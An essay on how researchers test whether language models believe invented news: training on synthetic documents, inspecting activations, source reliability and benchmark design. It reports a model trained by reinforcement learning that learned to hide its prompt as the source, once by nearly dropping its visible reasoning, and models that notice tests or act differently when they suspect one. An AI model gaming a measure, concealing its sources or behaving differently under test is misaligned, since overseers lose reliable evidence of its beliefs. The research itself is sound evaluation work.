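Training on synthetic documents requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to create a single model that would believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They put a fact in the tag, followed it with a document written as if the fact were true, and trained the model only on the document. They did this for thousands of facts, then put new facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

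Their main measure, the *belief rate*, excludes responses that openly rely on the prompt:

belief rate = responses that act on the fact and never cite the prompt / all responses

If a model answers "According to the provided facts, Andres Patel", the response counts as a failure, even if the reference to the facts appears only in its reasoning. Before training on documents about the new facts, Qwen3 8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about them. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix gives about 0.54 for 100 facts, so the 0.65 figure is uncertain, but the increase is large either way.

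The results would be very different if responses were scored without checking whether the model cites the prompt. In a separate test, the original model acted on false facts in its prompt in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The difference was even larger for a trained model with 27 billion parameters, which acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. A multiple-choice test that scores only the final option would report the 90% figure.

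Facts about events after the model's training cutoff, the category closest to invented news, generally did worst. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes them to the prompt. This seems plausible, because a model can present a false founding date for Apple as something it learned in training, but its training data contains nothing about an event in 2026.

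The same kind of event was the hardest for the strict probe to detect after a model was trained on documents. The way the news reaches a model may therefore matter more than its content. News that no earlier knowledge contradicts is easy to implant through training, but when it is given in a prompt, it is easy to recognize as coming from there.

The format of the fact also affected the belief rate. When Sutradhar and Roger replaced one-sentence facts with news articles, Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4.

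However, people can cite a source without doubting it. Someone who read about Patel's record in a newspaper would probably mention the newspaper, but might still be certain the record was real. For news in a prompt, the belief rate is a strict measure that can count an honest answer as a failure.

Other tests help show whether a right answer reflects belief. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model used the facts nearly as often as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after the end of its training data. On practical tasks, such as debugging code, it cited the prompt much more often. Sutradhar and Roger also challenged the models in conversation, twice telling them that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model maintained the false fact through both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%.

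### Why the belief rate is a poor training target

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt, rewarding it when it acted on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate, including for facts presented as news articles, where it stayed at 0.69 or above.

But the reward was nearly the same as the measure, so, as Sutradhar and Roger warn, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the facts any more than before. Their failed attempts show how this can happen. An early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the facts in 95% of responses, but when asked directly about new facts, it cited the prompt in 78–93% of the responses in which it acted on them. In another run, the belief rate reached 1.0 after the model had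 almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left hardly anywhere for it to mention its source.

The final model does better on tests that differ from its training questions, which is some evidence of a real change. It maintained the false facts through both challenges in 55% of conversations, compared with 47% before reinforcement learning. But it could also be persisting out of a habit of presenting tagged facts as its own knowledge.

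### Looking for signs of disbelief inside the model

Because behaviour is hard to trust after such training, Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a *Jacobian lens*. At each layer of the model, the lens multiplies the activations by a matrix that estimates their effect on the final layer, then converts the result into a ranked list of words. The researchers counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They took one set of measurements just after the model had read the fact in the tag:

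| Model | What was in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | True fact | 0.010 |

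The model trained to believe its tag showed almost no sign of recognizing new false facts as false. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the low counts are probably not due to a lens that no longer suits the model.

Some of the decline reflects a more general change, though. The count for a set of simple false statements placed in the prompt without the tag fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had made the models less likely to register falsehoods in the prompt, even when they were not supposed to believe them.

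The counts helped predict which facts a model would maintain, but only after reinforcement learning. Before it, the correlation between a fact's count and how often the model maintained the fact was 0.03, effectively zero. Afterwards it was −0.37, so the model tended to maintain a fact less often if the fact produced more falsity words.

The lens may also miss a model that answers as if the report were true but treats it as a story. The English list contains neither "fictional" nor "pretend", words one might expect from such a model. Slocum and colleagues found that their strict probe partly relied on features associated with hypothetical scenarios. Adding such words to the list would be an easy improvement.

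### Whether the model still tells real from invented

A trained model may also accept Patel because training has made it accept invented things in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift*. They ask a model whether something is real or fictional and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words:

credence that it is real = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

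The model's average credence for real things minus its average for made-up ones measures how well it distinguishes them. The difference is 100 percentage points if the model separates them perfectly and 0 if it cannot tell them apart.

Training on synthetic documents can badly damage a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Before training, Qwen3 14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training on documents about AI models with unusual behaviour, which were unrelated to the film, it gave a 53% chance.

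Nutter and colleagues propose a way to reduce the damage. Developers first train a *base model* on a large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through further training. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on their synthetic documents. In *grafting*, they train the base model on them instead, and add the resulting change in its weights to the assistant:

grafted weights = assistant weights + (base weights after training on the documents − base weights before)

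The two methods produced similar belief in the things described in the documents, but very different belief in other made-up things:

| Method, with Qwen3 14B | Credence in things from the documents | Credence in other made-up things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the assistant directly | 95% | 59% | 36 points |
| Grafting | 98% | 23% | 75 points |

The model also gave 59% credence to made-up claims it had never read, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks alone. The unread claims serve as a control, as held-out events do for accuracy.

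The damage was smaller with five false factual claims, which are closer to news. The separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 points to 67 with direct training and to 81 with grafting. Grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly (82%, compared with 93% for direct training). That difference does not explain why grafting did less damage, because at an earlier stage of direct training, when the level of belief was about the same as with grafting, the separation was only 60 points.

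Nutter and colleagues suspect that direct training interferes with what the model learned when it was trained as an assistant. To test this, they included the documents in the base model's training and then trained it as an assistant themselves. That model gave made-up things only 5 points more credence than a control without the documents. Grafting worked less well in this experiment, avoiding about a third of the drift, so it only partly reproduces the effect of learning the facts early.

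In a version of the same test, Sutradhar and Roger found that the separation between real and invented things was 94 points in the original model, 84 in their tag-trained model, and an average of 62 in models trained on documents about a single false fact. Slocum and colleagues used an easier protection, beginning each document with a marker that the model does not learn to produce. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, such a marker reduced credence in other made-up things from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

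### Four more tests for the Patel item

To find out whether a model believes the Patel report, researchers could add four tests to the multiple-choice question. Each should take place in a new conversation, so that one answer does not influence the next.

| Test | Example | Expected if the model believes the report | Evidence against belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | What is the highest average speed a man has reached over 100 m, to two decimal places? | 10.53 m/s, from Patel's time | 10.44 m/s, from Bolt's time |
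| Challenge | After the model names Patel: "Are you sure? I thought it was Bolt." | It keeps its answer and explains that 9.50 s beat Bolt's time | It immediately returns to Bolt |
| Free-text task | Write a short biography of Usain Bolt for a museum display. | It calls Bolt the former record holder | It calls Bolt the current record holder |
| Source question | How do you know who holds the record, and do you think that source is right? | It accepts the report as accurate | It explains that it was only following the report |

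The indirect question tests whether the model applies the news when nobody mentions Patel. A wrong answer may also come from poor arithmetic, so researchers should check which time the model used. A right answer shows that the model can use the news beyond the original question, but if the report is in its prompt, the model could still be answering according to the report without believing it.

The challenge needs a control, because some models give way to any objection. Researchers could object in the same way to a fact the model has certainly learned, such as that Bolt is Jamaican. If the model gives up that fact too, its changed answer about Patel shows deference to the user. If it keeps its answer about Bolt but changes the one about Patel, it probably holds the news less firmly, perhaps for good reason if it doubts the report.

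In the free-text task, the model has to decide whether the news is relevant. It also has a reason not to repeat news it doesn't believe, because museum visitors would read a false statement as fact. One biography that leaves out the current record doesn't show whether the model believes the news, so researchers should collect several. If a model chooses Patel in the multiple-choice test but repeatedly describes Bolt as the current record holder, the multiple-choice score measured only a narrow kind of use.

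How to interpret a model's answer to the source question depends on how it received the news. If the report is in the prompt, "I read it in the report you gave me" is the correct answer, and only the second half of the question tests belief. After fine-tuning, a model usually can't tell where it learned something and may invent a source. An invented newspaper article would not be evidence against belief, but an answer such as "I was asked to assume it" would suggest that the model is answering as if the news were true without believing it. This is the weakest of the four tests, because a model's account of its own answers may be wrong.

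A model with the report in its prompt might pass the indirect question, back down when challenged and describe Patel's record as something the user supplied. That model is best described as using the report. If a fine-tuned model passes all four tests and still recognizes Tomas Reiter, whom it has not read about, as unfamiliar, that is much better evidence that it believes the report. A model that pretended consistently enough could still give the same answers, so researchers who can access the model's activations should examine them too. They should also keep all four tests out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass them without believing the news.

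## When a model doubts the report

No sprinter called Andres Patel has run 100 m in 9.50 s, so a model would be wrong to believe the report. New News still gives credit only for the answer Patel. A model that reads the report, judges it false and answers Bolt gets the same score as a model that can't read it.

Some benchmarks instead reward models for not adopting false claims in the prompt. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news-style passages containing a false answer and counted adopting that answer as a failure. A model that adopts every claim in its prompt would do well on New News and badly on FutureBench.

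### Whether the model should accept the report

If the Patel question is only about the content of the news in the prompt, "Patel" is the correct answer even if the model judges the news to be false. If the question is about who the fastest man actually is, the correct answer depends on how much trust the report deserves.

There is good reason for a model to accept the Patel report. A model's training data does not cover later events, so real news will often be unexpected, and few users paste invented news into a chatbot. A model that rejected every unexpected report could not answer questions about current events. But the Patel report names no source, and a model that accepts unsupported claims is easy to mislead.

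Bayes' rule shows how to weigh these considerations. In its odds form, it is

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if the record fell) / P(report if it did not)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that someone has broken Bolt's record since its training ended, which is odds of 1 to 99. It then reads about Patel, either on the website of World Athletics, the sport's governing body, or in a post from an anonymous account that often makes up sports stories. With some illustrative numbers, the result is:

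| Source | Chance of such a report if the record fell | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the record fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Athletics | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 98.9% |
| Anonymous account | 90% | 30% | 3 | 2.9% |

The exact name and time matter little here, because they are hard to predict both in a true story and in a made-up one. The same sentence therefore justifies answering Patel if it comes from one source and Bolt if it comes from the other.

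New News gives no source, so the model has to estimate the likelihood ratio. Patel is the more probable answer only if the ratio is above 99. A model that puts it at 50 would give Patel a 34% chance and answer Bolt. That answer follows correctly from the model's estimates, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

The starting probability also depends on the date. If five years had passed since the model's training and it took this into account, it might start from a 5% chance that the record had fallen. A likelihood ratio of 50 would then make Patel about 72% likely. A model that underestimates how much time has passed will assign too low a probability to news.

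Models take a source's reliability into account to some extent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied a source's stated accuracy on previous questions while keeping the source and its claim the same. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. They adjusted in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount. If a source is right on 90% of four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly, its report favors Patel over Bolt by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / (0.1/3), or 27. That raises Patel's chance from 1% to only 21%.

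A benchmark that always rewards acceptance, such as New News, can't detect a model that accepts too much, because that fault would look like an ability. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) describes a small model, SmolLM3-3B, that behaved as if every explicit suggestion was credible, whether right or wrong. GPT-4o mini had the opposite fault and resisted even correct suggestions.

### How models treat untrustworthy sources

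*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured whether models act on differences between sources. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica and the New York Times to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry puts a disability institute's annual budget at $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

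The prompts labelled each document with a web address and told the model to discard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have said that it did not know. In the second, a trustworthy document gave a slightly different answer, which the model should have preferred. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the untrustworthy document. These are the error rates when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction and the trustworthy one, if any, was Britannica:

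| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Prefer Britannica's answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

When asked, all the models could say which sources were better, and the three that reason before answering (all but GPT-4o) nearly always chose Britannica's figure over the story's. But when the story was the only source, they usually repeated its figure. New News resembles the story-only task, because its prompt contains one report and nothing to compare it with. So a high in-context score on New News is weak evidence that a model found the report credible.

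The error rates in the second task overstate how gullible the models are, because "I don't know" also counts as an error. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated this task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but it declined to answer 22% of the time, so it rarely gave the unreliable site's answer. In one case, its response described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but did not choose between a yellow shirt and a pink one.

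Ahdritz and Kleiman also noticed that models sometimes suspected the facts were fictional. A model that declines to state the institute's budget may distrust fan fiction, or it may have recognized that the institute does not exist. Asking the same question with only the encyclopedia entry would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How plausibility affects acceptance

A model can also doubt a report because of its content. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions with documents that answered them, then altered the answers in the documents. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names to varying degrees, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

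When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models accepted an altered answer less often the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they had been in their own. In the steepest case, each 10-point rise in the probability of the model's original answer reduced acceptance by 4.5 points.

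By this measure the Patel report should be easy to accept, because 9.50 s is 99% of Bolt's time. The closest alteration in ClashEval, a factor of 0.8, would give 7.66 s. But numerical distance is only a rough guide to plausibility. One published example lists the Olympic record for 10,000 m speed skating as 49.45 s, although the best skaters take more than 12 minutes. GPT-4o accepted ten times that figure, which counts as an extreme error even though it is closer to the real record.

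FutureBench has more recent results and separates events a model could know about from later ones. Lai and Huang took 3,629 questions about real events and had Gemini 3 Flash write a true passage and a false one for each, of similar length and in the same news style. The basic prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge:

| Model | Adopted the false answer, events before cutoff | Adopted the false answer, events after cutoff | Gave the right answer from a true passage, events after cutoff |
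|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 resisted most false answers about older events, whose true answers it had often learned in training. For events after its cutoff, it accepted false passages about as often as true ones. It evidently relied mainly on prior knowledge to doubt a passage, and little in the passages revealed which were false. Fact-checking has the same limit. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp fall in accuracy when models trained on earlier data judged claims from 2025.

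A model should therefore rarely doubt invented reports that contradict nothing it has learned, like most of those in NeoQA and FictionalQA. It should be more likely to doubt the Patel report, because it has learned about Bolt. This difference makes it hard to compare scores between benchmarks, or between the five subjects of New News.

The prompt can affect a model's answer more than the report does. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. For events before the cutoff, this raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. For example, one false passage named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary. When asked who the nominee was, o4-mini answered correctly without the checking prompt but chose Castro with it.

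The likely reason is that this prompt also gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge. In a separate comparison on 902 later events, giving the passage priority raised adoption, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models tested. New News opens its prompt with "Given this news:", which may also give the report priority, so its in-context scores could change considerably with a different opening.

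A model may follow a report even after noticing a conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes *silent adoption*, where a model never registers the conflict, from *flagged adoption*, where it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and two open models mentioned conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Models were least likely to mention a conflict in the psychology dataset, which misled them most.

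### True news that models take for fiction

Some models have also doubted real news. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release, and Storyboard18 reported that it insisted the year was still 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images, but it kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it until a web search changed its answer.

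*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar problem with a nonfiction newsletter about AI. While editing it, Gemini 3 reasoned that the text must be fiction, partly because it was dated November 2025 and mentioned GPT-5, which the model took to be imaginary.

A model can answer correctly even when it doubts the report. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that Gemini 3, when asked in February 2026 who led the US Department of War, correctly named Pete Hegseth but described the search results in its reasoning as "alternate reality or satire". In another case, the model concluded that the results were simulated to test how it handled information about the future, and planned to answer as if they were real.

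In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they?* quotes ChatGPT's reply that the capture "didn't happen". ChatGPT also blamed sensational headlines and misinformation for the confusion, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Google's chatbot and Claude handled the question better. ChatGPT apparently answered from old training data without searching, so this case does not show that it would have rejected a report in its prompt.

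These are individual cases, so they don't show how often models doubt true news, and newer models may do it less. They still make a wrong answer about Patel harder to interpret. A model that doubts all news from after its training will also reject real reports, so its low score reflects a real weakness. But a model that rejects the Patel report because something in it seems invented may still handle real news well, in which case its score is misleadingly low.

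### Recognizing a test

A model may also treat invented news differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing models 1,000 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached 0.83.

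*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 746 transcripts. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to how often a model notices a test unprompted. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could also be told apart from real ones using the internal activations of all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

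Models judge whether something is a test partly by how it is written. Li and colleagues found that, for transcripts of real use, the model that generated the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like other models rated it. All the models rated transcripts from Claude models as less test-like than those from GPT or Gemini models. Having a different model rewrite the same news articles might therefore make them seem more or less like a test.

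It is less clear what models do with this knowledge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a team at Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes took a contrived situation to be a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and acted accordingly.

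These studies did not use invented news, so the effect of recognizing a test on invented-news scores is unknown. A model that recognizes the Patel question as a test may choose Patel because that is the answer the researchers want, or refuse because it suspects a trick. New News questions are easy to recognize as tests, since few real users follow a news report with four lettered options. For this reason alone, New News scores may not predict how a model will treat the same report in a search result.

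### A matched set of real and invented reports

Researchers could measure how well invented news substitutes for real news by pairing each invented report with a real one published after the model was trained. For a model trained before the 2026 World Cup, one report could give the true result of the final, Spain's 1-0 win over Argentina. The other could say that France beat Brazil by the same score. Both reports would come with the same question and the same options: Spain, Argentina, France and Brazil.

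If the model accepts 90% of the real reports and 89% of the invented ones, invention makes little difference. If it accepts only 70% of the invented ones, benchmarks of invented news underestimate how well it uses real news. The comparison needs many pairs of real and invented reports. If the model accepts only one of the two reports in 20% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is about √(0.2/100), or 4.5 percentage points, with 100 pairs and 1.5 points with 900.

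FutureBench comes closest to this design. Its results suggest that models can rarely tell a false detail about a recent event from a true one. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote all of FutureBench's passages, and the false ones still concern real events. Models may react differently to a real newspaper article or to an entirely invented event.

A benchmark could separate these effects by having people and a language model each write reports of both real and invented events. The tested models are reacting to the writing if they doubt everything the language model wrote, and to the content if they doubt the invented events no matter who wrote the reports.

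The two reports in a pair should otherwise have the same wording. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of changing the names in accounts of news events. Swapping names within a fixed text changed models' responses less than regenerating the whole narrative. If researchers wrote the Spanish and French reports separately, a model could accept one more readily because of how it was written. The reports should also be equally plausible, because Canada's victory in New News would be harder to believe than Spain's even if both were invented.

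It is also difficult to find real events that the model does not know. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model when each of 20 events took place and what it could recall, then kept the eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge. However, *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models may state a cutoff that is too early, and that some have several partial cutoffs. It is safer to ask the model every question without the news first, as Lai and Huang did. Models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% correctly for events after their cutoffs.

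The real half of the set would also go out of date, like any test built on real news. Lai and Huang suggest keeping the old questions to track changes between models and adding newer events as a separate group.

### Asking the question differently

**Stating the source.** If the prompt attributes the Patel report to World Athletics, it is reasonable for the model to accept it. A second version of the prompt could attribute the report to an anonymous account, to test whether the model then trusts it less. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes a stricter design in which different sources give conflicting but equally plausible facts. Here, World Athletics could credit the run to Patel and the anonymous account to Tomas Reiter, so the model's choice would depend on the source.

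When a benchmark attributes invented news to a source, its score also measures how a model reacts to the source label. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers much more when the same information supposedly came from human experts, whether it was right or wrong. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats a source's identity and its past reliability as separate features. A benchmark could also vary them separately, for example by giving an unknown website an excellent record. Attributing invented news to a real organization also creates a false quotation that could circulate outside the test.

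**Asking for a probability.** Researchers can ask the model how likely it is that Patel holds the record, once without the report and once with it. If the answer rises from 1% to 60%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1.5, so the model has treated the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 149. This ratio measures how much weight the model gives the report, separately from how unlikely it rated the claim beforehand. The report has also influenced a model that moves from 1% to 30%, even though that model would still answer Bolt when asked who holds the record.

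Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this method on everyday situations. A model estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading one new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 model set-ups, the estimates moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller with the "Someone said that" opening, so these 13 gave less weight to hearsay, as a careful reader would.

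The main weakness is that models' estimates are often close to 0% or 100%. If an estimate is 0% before the report and 100% after it, the likelihood ratio is undefined. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced such extreme answers in Jhang's experiments, but in most set-ups it also made the estimates less responsive to the new sentence. Researchers also have no correct probability to score the estimates against unless they specify how reliable the source is. They can still check that the estimate is higher for World Athletics than for the anonymous account.

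**Asking what the report says and what is true.** Two separate questions remove the ambiguity in the original one. The first is "According to the report, who is the fastest man over 100 m?" The second is "Who do you think actually holds the record?" The answers distinguish several kinds of model that New News scores together:

| According to the report | Actually | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
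| Patel | Patel | The model read the report and accepts it |
| Patel | Bolt | The model read the report but doubts it |
| Bolt | Bolt | The model misread or ignored the report |
| Bolt | Patel | The model is confused or guessing |

This remedy takes the least work, but the word "actually" hints that the report may be false, so some models will doubt it only because of the wording. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking the same two questions about real reports. They also need to ask the two questions in separate conversations.

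Only the first question has a fixed correct answer. For the second, researchers would have to either name a source that settles the matter or mark neither answer wrong and report how often the model accepts the news. The first question also makes no sense in the fine-tuned condition. A model that answers Bolt in that condition may have failed to learn the news, or may have learned it and rejected it. Asking whether it has ever read of a sprinter called Andres Patel could help distinguish these cases, although the model may be unable to report what was in its training data.
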